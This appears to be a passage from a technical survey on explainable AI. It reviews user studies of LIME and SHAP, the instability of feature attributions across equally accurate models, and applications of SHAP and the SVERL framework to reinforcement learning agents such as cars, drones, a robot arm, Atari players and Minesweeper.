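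Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME scored among the highest, at 5.4 out of 7 for tabular data and 4.8 for text. But Hase and Bansal found no sign that students predicted the model better after explanations they rated highly. Users' ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it.

Finding a model's faults from its explanations is harder still. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model trained on census data with six common problems built in. Five participants used the SHAP package and six used a GAM with its own charts. On average they noticed 2.5 of the problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Kaur and colleagues had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which made predicted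 income jump at that age. Only four participants questioned the jump. One GAM user wrote that the reason was unclear but the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". Only three participants noticed that two columns held the same information about education. The participants' average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, as they should have. But few said anything looked suspicious, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. People using SHAP also read their charts less accurately than people using the GAM.

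Neither part of the study had a group working without any tool, so it doesn't show whether SHAP helped or hurt. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) nevertheless cites it in arguing that adopting current explanation methods may be worse than doing without them. In LIME's own experiments, explanations did help expose an obvious fault, since most students recognized that the wolf classifier was relying on snow once they saw them. An age of 38 is harder to spot as a sign of a fault because it looks normal, so a user who sees nothing wrong in an explanation has learned little about whether the model is sound.

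The builder of a model can also deliberately make explanations misleading if the explanation method queries the model on unrealistic inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) still lists manipulation among the weaknesses of explanations.

### What causes the outcome in the world

An attribution describes one model, and another model trained on the same data may work differently. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten variables for 1,500 people in the UK Biobank. The models were about equally accurate, and their three most important features according to SHAP were mostly the same, but the order of the rest varied widely. Body mass index came third in one model, seventh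 in another and last in the other two. In LIME's explanations for one person, alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack classification in two of the models and against it in the other two.

Salih and colleagues treat this dependence on the model as a limitation of both methods. It is an advantage for someone studying a particular model, because explanations of different models ought to differ. But it is a serious problem for a doctor who reads the ranking as a list of what causes heart attacks. Drinking cannot both raise and lower the same person's risk, and the models' accuracy gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

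Vidal and Ferry call the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this effect to prove that, when features are strongly related, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose two equally good models use a pair of related features, and one relies more on the first while the other relies more on the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete one must put one feature ahead of the other. Whichever feature is ahead, the ranking is unfaithful to one of the models. The proof has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

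The size of the problem depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, *The Attribution Impossibility* derives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the attributions of two features with correlation $\rho$, or about 5 when $\rho = 0.9$. For Lasso, which can drop one of the two features, the ratio is infinite. Combining many models makes a feature ranking more stable, which helps a researcher looking for patterns in the data, but an applicant refused by one model still needs an explanation of that model.

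## First uses on deep reinforcement learning agents, 2019 to 2022

An agent's policy maps numeric inputs to numeric outputs, as a loan model does, so researchers could apply LIME and SHAP to deep reinforcement learning agents without changing either method. From 2019, they used them on agents that controlled traffic signals, power grids, drones, ships and cars. Most used SHAP, usually Kernel SHAP, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

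### Setting up the explanation

SHAP explains a single numerical output, so the user has to choose which of an agent's outputs to explain. If the action is a quantity, such as a car's acceleration, SHAP can explain it directly. An agent that sets several quantities at once needs a separate set of SHAP values for each.

When an agent chooses among options, such as which road gets a green light, SHAP can explain the probability that it chooses a given option. Explaining the option's number wouldn't work, because SHAP averages outputs and the average of options 2 and 10 is not option 6. The probabilities of all the options add up to 1, so by linearity each feature's SHAP values add up to zero across the options. If a queue on one road adds 12 percentage points to the probability of one signal, it must lower the others' probabilities by 12 points in total.

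One can also explain a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect. This differs from explaining the agent's choice of action, since a car on an empty road may have a high expected return whatever it does next. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) classified six of the early studies as explaining a policy and two, both on power grids, as explaining a state-value function. They argued that neither kind of explanation shows what a feature contributes to the agent's performance.

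The background data are also unusual because the agent generates them. Researchers typically run the trained agent and record the states it visits. The base value is the agent's average action over those states, and the attributions depend on which states were recorded. If the speed limit never changed during a car's test drive, marginal removal would give the limit a SHAP value of zero throughout the drive, even if the agent obeyed it closely.

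Four of the studies made these choices as follows:

| Agent | Output explained | Features | Replacement for missing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | acceleration | 7 state features | states from a test drive |
| Drone | 3 speed commands | 6 state features and the network's own image features | one reference input |
| Robot arm | 4 commands | 8 state features | states from 13 real episodes |
| Atari player (LIME) | value of the chosen action | image patches | black |

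### Cars, drones and other early applications

The car is the easiest to follow. Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, trained an agent to drive a simulated car along a single lane. Its one action runs from −1, the hardest braking, to +1, full acceleration. It observes the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, and the next two limits with the distances to them. At one point in the test drive, the car was travelling at 21.7 metres per second, shortly after the limit had risen to 33.3, and the agent chose full acceleration:

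| Part of the explanation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base value | +0.08 |
| Speed | −0.78 |
| Previous acceleration | +0.09 |
| Current speed limit | +1.45 |
| The four features for upcoming limits | +0.16 |
| Action | +1.00 |

Liessner and colleagues concluded that the agent accelerated mainly because of the high speed limit, which is a fair reading as long as the comparison is understood to be with the rest of the test drive. To show the whole drive at once, they plotted each feature against distance and coloured the line by its SHAP value, calling the result an RL-SHAP diagram. The line for the distance to the next speed limit turns blue about 300 metres in, because a lower limit is approaching and makes the agent ease off.

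The diagram also shows that the agent tends to keep accelerating if it was already accelerating. Liessner and colleagues traced this to the reward, which penalizes jerky driving. They could do so because they had written the reward themselves. The reward is not an input to the policy, so it has no SHAP value, and a reader could not learn the reason for this behavior from the diagram alone.

They tested the agent on a realistic drive because random inputs might include combinations of values it had not encountered in training. Removing features reintroduces some of these combinations because it mixes values from different moments of the drive. For instance, when only one change of speed limit lies ahead, the agent normally receives the same number for both upcoming limits, but a mixed input can contain two different numbers.

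*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) explains the commands of a drone that flies around obstacles to a goal. The drone receives a depth image and six state features, and sets its forward, vertical and turning speeds. The paper uses Deep SHAP, which is fast enough to run during a flight, to attribute each command to the state features and to a few features that the drone's neural network extracts from the image. The paper then uses the SHAP values of the image features to weight a heat map. In one case, the drone slowed, climbed and turned right, and the heat map highlighted the left edge of a large stone in front of it.

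They chose a single reference input instead of background data. In it, the view is clear, the drone is at rest and the goal is 70 metres straight ahead. For this input, the network outputs a forward speed of 3.71 metres per second and a right turn of 4.15 degrees per second. The system also describes each command in words by comparing it with the reference command.

This leads to some strange explanations. At the start of one flight, when the drone had hardly begun to move, the description was "slow down, keep altitude and turn right". "Slow down" meant only that the commanded speed was below 3.71. The reference also hides the network's tendency to turn right even when nothing is in the way and the goal is straight ahead. Because the explanations measure steering relative to that turn, they never attribute it to any feature. He and colleagues admitted that some explanations made no sense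 and attributed this to imperfect training, as the drone reached its goal in only about 75% of flights. At least for "slow down", the choice of reference seems a likelier cause.

The agents in the traffic studies chose among options rather than setting quantities. Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, trained an agent on real traffic data from a roundabout with 11 signal phases, then used SHAP to estimate how the road detectors affected its choice of phase. They reported meaningful explanations, although Liessner and colleagues note that overfitting and unintuitive explanations remained a problem. Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, used SHAP to show how each feature affects the value an agent estimates for each action. The power-grid work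 dates back to 2020, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues published its final form in 2022 as *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*.

*Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and a linear model tree on an agent that docks a ship. The linear model tree, a decision tree with a small linear formula in each leaf, produced explanations fastest. A follow-up, *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, argued that SHAP and LIME can be too slow for robots that act in real time. For example, if a drone controller issues ten commands a second, an explanation that takes three seconds arrives 30 decisions late.

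These studies showed that SHAP can produce readable explanations of an agent's decisions. They gave much less evidence that the explanations were correct, because researchers mostly checked whether the attributions for a few decisions made sense to someone who knew the task.

### The robot arm and the lever

In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation Controlled using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) explained the controller's decisions with both Kernel SHAP and causal SHAP to judge which explanation was better. Causal SHAP counts a feature's influence on other features as part of that feature's contribution.

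The agent controls a small robot arm that has to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. It gets a reward of −1 at every step until the lever is within 0.025 radians (about 1.4 degrees) of the target. Its eight state features are:

- the angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist joints
- the gap between the gripper's two fingers
- the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever
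- the lever's current angle and its target angle

Three of the four actions move the joints, and the fourth opens or closes the gripper. Each action has one SHAP value per feature, so a single decision has 32. Remman and colleagues had already cut the number of features, mainly to make the attributions easier to read.

They trained the agent in two simulators, then ran it on the real arm for 15 episodes. They picked three events from episodes 1 and 3 to explain: the arm pushing the lever, the gripper grasping it, and the arm pulling it. The other 13 episodes served as background data. The target angle is fixed within each episode, so the background data contains at most 13 different targets but many more states.

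Remman and colleagues gave causal SHAP an order of influence among the features: the target angle first, then the three joint angles, then the gripper gap and the two distances, and finally the lever's angle. They acknowledged that parts of this order were wrong. The target influences none of the other features, and the joints don't open the gripper, but the software didn't let them specify either fact.

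In the pushing event, both methods found that nearly every feature contributed to keeping the gripper closed and that the gripper gap mattered least for moving the joints. They differed on which features the agent uses to locate its arm. Kernel SHAP generally gave more weight to the two distances to the lever, which made up more than half of the total attribution for three of the four actions in the pulling event. Causal SHAP generally gave more weight to the joint angles.

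Remman and colleagues preferred the causal version. The agent's actions move the joints, and it is hard to control something without knowing where it is, so they thought that the joint angles should rank near the top. They concluded that adding causal knowledge can bring explanations closer to human intuition. (One sentence in the paper has marginal SHAP values representing only "indirect" effects. This is a misprint for "direct", as the rest of the paper makes clear.)

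The trouble is that causal SHAP would have moved credit towards the joints whether or not the network uses them. Suppose, to simplify, that one joint angle fully determines one distance, and that the policy reads only one of the two:

| The policy reads | Kernel SHAP | Causal SHAP, joint before distance |
|---|---|---|
| only the joint angle | all credit to the joint | all credit to the joint |
| only the distance | all credit to the distance | half to each |

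The second row repeats the copied-feature example, with the ignored feature as the cause. The joint never gets less than half the credit. So when causal SHAP favours the joints, this mainly shows that the method follows the order it was given. Kernel SHAP might describe the network more accurately, because the network could well rely on the distances and largely ignore the joint angles.

Intuition about how an arm should work concerns good policies, so it is only indirect evidence about this one. If the network had learned something odd, a correct explanation would look odd too. Remman and colleagues also applied the standard unevenly. In the grasping event, causal SHAP gave the lever's angle the lowest attribution of any feature, while Kernel SHAP gave it the highest. They called the causal result "curious", since the lever's position should matter a great deal when grasping it, but they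 explained it by the causal order and did not count it against the method.

The problem there probably comes from the causal order, which treats the arm as a cause of the lever's angle. That is right once the arm is pushing or pulling. At the moment of grasping, though, the arm had not yet moved the lever, and the lever's angle had influenced the arm's position because the agent had brought the gripper to wherever the lever was. An agent reacts to its surroundings and then changes them, so its state features can influence each other in both directions over an episode, which one fixed order cannot describe. This problem did not arise in the bicycle rental example from the causal SHAP literature, because renting a bicycle does not change the season.

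A more direct test would change the joint readings while holding the distances fixed and check whether the commands change. This would show which inputs the network uses, without anyone having to judge what is intuitive. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless says that the lever results highlight the benefits of causal SHAP.

### Four Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, replaced intuition with measurements. They compared five methods that alter parts of the screen, observe how the agent's output changes, and produce a saliency map, a picture of how much each pixel matters. Besides LIME, they tested:

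- Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers one small square at a time
- Noise Sensitivity, which blurs one small circle at a time
- RISE, which hides random parts of the screen and averages the results
- SARFA, which was designed for agents and looks for regions that affect the chosen action in particular

SHAP was not among them. The agents played Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and the final tests used 1,000 states from each game.

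All four agents were deep Q-networks. Such a network outputs one number for each action, the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, and the agent picks the action with the highest number. Each number combines the worth of the state with the worth of the action. Suppose the outputs are 51 for moving left, 50 for staying put and 49 for moving right. Almost all of the 51 reflects a game that is going well. The reason to go left lies in the small differences between the outputs. Reinforcement learning researchers separate the two with the advantage,

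$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ and $V(s)$ is the value of the state. If $V(s)$ is taken as the average output, 50, the advantage of moving left is 1.

An explanation of the 51 can therefore be accurate without explaining why the agent went left. If the score display adds 20 to the value of every action, its SHAP value is 20 for the value of "left" but zero for the advantage of "left". In the benchmark, every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the score, which indicates how well the game is going but is a poor reason to choose any particular direction. Huber and colleagues measured the two quantities separately for this reason.

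#### Scrambling the network

Their first test, which other researchers had devised for image classifiers, checks whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. The test replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compares a new map with the original after each layer. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be describing the network's reasoning.

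Most of the methods passed, but Noise Sensitivity's results barely changed when the output layer was scrambled. The method adds up the changes in all the actions' values instead of measuring only the change in the chosen action's value. When Huber and colleagues modified it to use only the chosen action, the problem largely disappeared.

LIME passed on two of the three similarity measures and appeared to fail on the third, which compares the edges in the two maps. The failure is probably an artefact of LIME's superpixels. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same weight, so its maps have sharp borders between superpixels, and these borders depend only on the picture, not on the network. Two LIME maps of the same screen can therefore differ in every weight and still have edges in the same places.

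Passing this test is a low bar, because a map can depend on the network and still be wrong about it.

#### Revealing the screen

The second test, the insertion metric, checks whether the pixels that a map ranks highest really drive the output:

1. Start with a screen that is entirely black or entirely random noise.
2. Reveal the 84 pixels that the map ranks highest, about 1.2% of the screen.
3. Run the agent and record its output for the action it chose on the full screen.
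4. Reveal the next 84 pixels, and continue until the whole screen is visible.
5. Plot the recorded outputs and take the area under the curve.

A good map should reveal the important pixels early, so the curve should rise early and the area should be large. Huber and colleagues recorded both the action's value, as a multiple of its value on the full screen, and its advantage. As a baseline they used random maps. The table gives the results for screens that start out black, with LIME represented by the best of the three versions they tested, each of which used a different segmentation program:

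| Game | Value: LIME | Value: Occlusion | Value: random map | Advantage: LIME | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 7.48 | 3.16 | 2.13 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 5.12 | 5.65 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

LIME did best on Breakout, where a version of it led in three of the four tests, counting those with random noise. In the other games, it was competitive on value but well behind SARFA on advantage, so it was better at showing why the agent rated the state highly than why the agent preferred one action.

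Every value curve ends at 1, when the full screen is visible, so an area of 7.48 suggests that the agent valued partly revealed screens several times as highly as the full one. This overshoot counts as success under the metric, which makes the figure less impressive than it looks. The scores also varied widely between states, with a standard deviation of 9.6 for this result.

LIME did much worse when the tests used random noise instead of black. All three versions of LIME scored below the random maps in five of the eight tests. In two of those five, the tests of the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, every other method in the main comparison also scored below the random maps.

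The reason seems to be that LIME hid superpixels by painting them black, so its maps describe how the agent reacts to black patches. Huber and colleagues confirmed that the filler matters by switching Occlusion Sensitivity from black squares to grey ones. For the value in Pac-Man, Occlusion Sensitivity's score on noisy screens rose from 0.54 to 2.98, while its score on black screens fell from 3.08 to 0.32, below the random maps. The choice of filler, part of the earlier dispute over how to remove features, can therefore turn one of the best methods into one of the worst.

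None of these fillers produces a screen from a real game, and the agents sometimes gave a fully hidden screen a higher value than the original. The benchmark therefore can't show which map is most faithful to the agent during normal play. It does show that a user should choose the output and the filler before choosing the method. For these agents, SARFA was the better choice for explaining why an agent preferred one action to another, and Occlusion Sensitivity or RISE was better for explaining the value of the state.

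Speed also limited the comparison. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept the best that took no more than about three seconds per map. Some of the LIME settings they rejected scored higher but took over ten seconds, and the slowest took 34.

### Decisions with delayed effects

Unlike a loan model's prediction, which stands alone, an agent's action matters mostly for what it leads to. The agent may choose a move because of a reward many steps away that nothing on the current screen shows. A feature can also have a large effect on the agent's actions but little effect on its return, or the reverse.

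Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how closely a feature's SHAP values match its effect on the agent's performance. They trained agents for six simulated control tasks, one landing a spacecraft and five moving robots with various numbers of joints. For each state feature, they averaged the absolute Kernel SHAP values over 1,000 states and all the agent's actions, after adjusting for how much each action varies. They then hid the feature from the agent by fixing it at its average, and recorded the return over 100 episodes. If SHAP values identify the features that matter for success, hiding a feature with a higher average should reduce the return more, and the correlation between that average and the return should be near −1.

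| Task | State features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot that falls over easily. Hiding any one of its 11 features caused a large loss of almost the same size, whatever the feature's SHAP score. In the other tasks too, when hiding a low-scoring feature caused a large loss, the robot had typically fallen over or left the range of positions the simulator allows. A feature that changes the action only slightly may still keep the robot upright.

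The hopper result partly reflects the test itself. Engelhardt and colleagues trained new agents, each without access to one of the features, and most reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the full agent. The missing information was therefore seldom essential, but the original agent performed badly when a reading froze. Hiding several features together could also make an agent fail even if it had still worked when each was hidden separately, which is the "1 OR 1" problem.

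Engelhardt and colleagues had more encouraging results on how much background data SHAP needs. They compared small sets of background states with a set of 1,000 and found that five states were enough to keep the typical error well below the normal spread of the SHAP values. That standard is better suited to averages over many decisions than to an explanation of one decision. Choosing the states by clustering worked better than drawing them at random.

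They also warn that when a feature's SHAP value changes sign over time, its role has not necessarily reversed. In the swimmer, the sideways speed of the tip had a large positive SHAP value for one of the two motors until about step 10, and then a large negative one. The feature's SHAP value had the same sign as the motor's command throughout, and the command swings from positive to negative in every stroke. The SHAP values of all the features must add up to the command minus its average, so they change as the command does.

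Engineers still explain agents one decision at a time. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses SHAP on an agent that runs an industrial compressed-air system. The paper averages the SHAP values to rank the inputs, plots them against the input values to check whether the agent has learned physically plausible relationships, and breaks down individual decisions when something unusual happens.

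*SPOTting the Future* (2026) returns to traffic signals, with a human operator who must decide whether to follow the agent's recommendation. It explains a recommendation by predicting what is likely to follow, and reports that this reveals critical warning signs that SHAP misses when applied to a single time step. The researchers designed the test disruption to expose this weakness, so it is still unclear how often single-step SHAP would mislead an operator on an ordinary day.

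## Explaining behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately: SVERL since 2023

When SHAP gives one of an agent's state features a large number, an engineer could take it as the reason for the agent's action, as a sign that the agent needs the feature to do well, or as a clue to how much reward lies ahead. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues objected that earlier studies had run SHAP on a policy or a value function without working out which of these the numbers described. Their own framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), separates the three questions. In an extension published in 2025, they named the three targets behaviour, outcomes and predictions:

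| Target | Question | Worth of a coalition of features |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Why did the agent do this? | the probability of the action, given only those features |
| Outcomes | What does the agent need to see to do well here? | the return the agent would get if it saw only those features |
| Predictions | Why do we expect this return? | an observer's estimate of the return from only those features, while the agent sees everything |

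### What the earlier explanations left out

A grid two squares wide and three high illustrates the difference between outcomes and predictions. The agent starts in either of the bottom squares with equal probability. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the top row adds 10. The best move is North in every square, so the return is 8 from the two bottom squares and 9 from the two middle ones. The agent visits these four squares equally often, so the average return is 8.5.

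Beechey and colleagues calculated the Shapley values of these returns for the bottom-left square, state 1. Learning that y = 1 lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8, whether or not x is already known, so y gets −0.5 and x gets 0. But an agent that couldn't see y would still go North and collect 8. The −0.5 correctly explains the estimate, but it doesn't measure the effect of y on the agent's performance.

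In noughts and crosses, the same kind of explanation misses features that do matter. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. A draw is worth 0, so the value function is 0 in every position and none of the nine squares gets any credit. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent has to block. An outcome explanation gives those two marks the most credit, because an agent that couldn't see them might play elsewhere and lose.

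Explaining the policy instead of the value function leaves a different gap, because it doesn't show how a feature affects the outcome. Suppose a car reaches a junction where the left and right routes to its destination are equally short, and its policy is to turn left if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't. The explanation rightly gives the sign a lot of credit for the left turn, but it doesn't show that the journey would have been the same length without the sign.

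SVERL does not invalidate the earlier calculations. In the 2025 extension, Beechey and colleagues treat most of them as special cases of SVERL that use marginal removal. SHAP values of a value function explain predictions, and SHAP values of a car's acceleration explain behaviour. No earlier study had explained outcomes, which engineers usually care about most.

### The three characteristic functions

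Let $s$ be the state to explain and $C$ a coalition of its features. Let $S$ be a state drawn from those the agent visits under its policy $\pi$, in proportion to how often it visits them. For behaviour, the characteristic function is the average probability of action $a$ over the visited states that match $s$ on the features in $C$:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C)=E[\,\pi(S,a)\mid S_C=s_C\,]$$

For predictions, it is the average of the estimated return, $\hat v$, over the same states:

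$$\hat v_s(C)=E[\,\hat v(S)\mid S_C=s_C\,]$$

Both are ordinary conditional removal. Outcomes need an extra step, because the agent has to act on what it can see:

$$\tilde v_s(C)=E_\mu[\,G_t\mid S_t=s\,]$$

Here $G_t$ is the return, and $\mu$ is a modified policy. It uses the averaged probabilities $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ whenever the agent is in state $s$, and the original policy everywhere else. To explain an outcome, one therefore does the following:

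1. Run the agent and record how often it visits each state.
2. For each coalition, find the visited states that match $s$ on the coalition's features, and average the agent's action probabilities over them.
3. Let the agent act with these averaged probabilities in $s$ and normally elsewhere, and measure its average return.
4. Put the returns for all the coalitions into Shapley's formula.

Averaging can give probability to a move that is impossible in $s$, such as marking an occupied square. One then sets that probability to zero and scales up the others.

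The 2025 extension works through a longer version of the road-sign example. Each sign now shows a direction and a distance. The first says "right, 10 miles" and the second "left, 2 miles", and the car follows both. Either turn at the first junction leads to the destination by an equally short route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. Each turn costs 1 and arriving earns 10. Direction and distance get equal credit throughout:

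| Credit for each feature | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the second junction, a car that sees neither feature turns each way half the time. It gets 9 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, an average of 4. Either feature alone restores the return to 9, so the two share the gain of 5. At the first junction, the car gets 8 whichever way it turns, so the sign affects behaviour but not the outcome. The prediction there is negative because "10 miles" and "right" both show that the car still has two turns to make.

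### Why SVERL uses the states the agent visits

SVERL uses conditional removal because marginal removal would mix features from different states, which can produce states that could never occur. In Minesweeper, for example, opening a square with no neighbouring mines automatically opens the squares around it, but a mixed board could show a 0 next to an unopened square.

Beechey and colleagues also prove that, of all policies that use only the features in $C$, the averaged policy has the smallest mean squared difference from the agent's own action probabilities over the visited states. Any remaining difference therefore reflects what the hidden features contributed to the agent's choices.

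Beechey and colleagues considered retraining the agent on fewer features, as in the original Shapley regression values. But training may not settle on a policy when the agent can't see enough, and if the original agent was mediocre, a retrained one might behave quite differently. Putting a special "missing" value into the network doesn't help, because the network never learned what that value means. They report that Wäldchen, Pokutta and Huber trained agents with hidden features in 2022, but had to limit how many features they hid to keep the training stable. That limit is a problem because Shapley's formula needs every coalition, including those with almost every feature hidden.

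### Local and global outcome explanations

A second gridworld shows what outcome explanations look like when the best move varies between states. The agent starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability. From state 1 it has to go East into state 2, and from there North through states 3 and 4 to the goal. A wrong move carries a penalty of 1 and leaves the agent where it was. The grid also has a fifth square, which the agent never enters.

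The agent spends one-seventh of its time in state 1 and two-sevenths in each of the other three states. So if it sees neither coordinate, it goes North with probability 6/7 and East with probability 1/7.

| Features seen | State 1: chance of going East | State 1: return | State 2: chance of going North | State 2: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/7 | 0 | 6/7 | 6.83 |
| y only | 1/3 | 4 | 2/3 | 6.5 |
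| x only | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

In state 1, Shapley's formula gives x a contribution of 4 and y a contribution of 2. The agent can act correctly from x alone only because it never visits the fifth square, which has the same x coordinate. In state 2, x gets +0.33 and y gets −0.17. Seeing only that it is in the bottom row makes the agent more likely to choose East, so it does worse with y alone than with neither coordinate.

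These are local explanations, since they hide features in one state at a time. For a global explanation, SVERL hides the features in every state, calculates the Shapley values for each starting state, and averages them over the states the agent visits. Someone could use this to decide, for instance, whether clearer road markings would help self-driving cars more than better signs. For the second gridworld, Beechey and colleagues reported global contributions of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. Applying the published definitions to this layout gives about 0.86 and 0.36 instead, though x still contributes more than twice as much as y.

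In a third gridworld, explanations of the policy and of the outcome gave the coordinates different relative importance. In one state, x added more than y to the probability of the best action, but the two contributed equally to the return because seeing x also made the worst action more likely. An explanation of the best action's probability doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other actions.

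### Minesweeper and the taxi

The largest problem Beechey and colleagues tried was Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board with two mines, which has about 175,000 states. Each of the 16 squares is a feature. They explained two successive positions from one game, and in both the same square had by far the largest outcome contribution. In the first position the square was still unopened, and opening it was the agent's best move. In the second, it showed the only number that revealed where the second mine was. Several squares revealed the first mine, so each of them contributed little.

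In the second position, the two unopened squares that hid mines had negative contributions. A possible reason is that seeing a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. The outcome explanation alone couldn't confirm this, so Beechey and colleagues also explained the policy, and found that each unopened square did raise the probability of the agent opening it.

The taxi problem is a standard test in which an agent drives around a 5 × 5 grid, picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drops them at another. The agent loses 1 point for each action and a further 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place, and it gains 20 for a correct delivery. The state features are the taxi's x and y coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination.

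Before the pick-up, the passenger's location made a large contribution to the return, as expected, but the destination made a negative one. An agent given the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive to the destination, which wastes time while the taxi is empty. Once the passenger was on board, both features contributed positively. In the 2025 extension, Beechey and colleagues describe a small negative contribution from the destination to the probability of the best action, and offer the same explanation more cautiously.

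### What the 2025 extension adds

The 2023 paper concentrated on outcomes. The extension treats behaviour, outcomes and predictions equally and states Shapley's conditions separately for each. It also covers agents whose actions are quantities, such as the torque on a joint, by explaining the average action instead of a probability. It gives no worked example of this.

The linearity condition is less natural for agents than it looks. An agent that switches between two policies visits different states from an agent that follows either one, and SVERL averages over visited states. A feature's contribution for the mixed agent therefore generally differs from the weighted average of its contributions under the two policies, although linearity is supposed to make them equal. Shapley's uniqueness proof still holds, because it applies to the games regardless of where they come from.

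A small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind shows how the three explanations can differ within a single episode. The secret code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. A wrong guess costs 1. After each guess, the agent learns how many letters are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. In this episode the code is AB:

| Position | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
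|---|---|---|---|
| Empty board; agent guesses AA | empty first row: positive | nothing | empty first row: negative |
| One letter of AA is in place; agent guesses BA | that clue: positive | that clue: positive | that clue: negative |
| Both letters of BA are misplaced; agent guesses AB | last guess and its clues: positive | last guess and its clues: positive | last guess and its clues: positive |

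The empty row shows the agent that this is its first guess, but seeing the row doesn't improve the return because every first guess is equally good. In the second position, the clue helps the agent choose, but it is also bad news because it leaves two possible codes, while a clue of 0 would have left only one. A reader who saw only the prediction might conclude that the agent would be better off without the clue.

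In another example, the agent has two dice and needs a total of at least 10. It can re-roll either die, both or neither, and after each action the game ends with probability ½. With a 3 and a 6, the estimated return is 0.67, close to the average of 0.66, but the 3 contributes −0.22 and the 6 contributes +0.23. In every state, the agent re-rolls a die exactly when that die's contribution to the prediction is negative. Beechey and colleagues suggest that agents could use these contributions to decide what to change. This works here because the agent can change each die separately. In the first gridworld, y has a negative contribution in the bottom row, but the agent already goes North there.

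The extension also shows that a feature's contributions to behaviour and predictions always average to zero over the states the agent visits, so this average can't measure how much the feature matters overall. In the first gridworld, y contributes −0.5 to the prediction in the bottom row and +0.5 in the middle row. The same cancellation happens for any policy, because the characteristic function of every coalition has the same average over the visited states, so adding a feature changes nothing on average. Averaging the absolute values, as Engelhardt and colleagues did in their test of SHAP, avoids the problem. Contributions to outcomes don't have to cancel, because the agent gets less reward when features are hidden from it.

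### How far to trust the explanations

Beechey and colleagues judged SVERL mainly by whether its explanations matched and added to human intuition. The taxi results show that this standard can be unreliable. The 2023 paper reported that y contributed much more than x before the pick-up, and gave a sensible reason. A taxi that sees only its x coordinate might be level with the passenger, so it is more likely to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place, and seeing y as well prevents this. The 2025 extension corrects the labels for x and y, which had been swapped, so this convincing reasoning had explained an incorrect result.

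They attribute the mistake to looking at only one or two coalitions, whereas a Shapley value averages over all of them. This diagnosis is fair and applies to most of the verbal explanations in both papers. The gridworld and road-sign results are easier to trust because a reader can check all four coalitions by hand. For Minesweeper, which has 65,536 coalitions, the follow-up test of the unopened squares is better evidence than the verbal explanation that prompted it.

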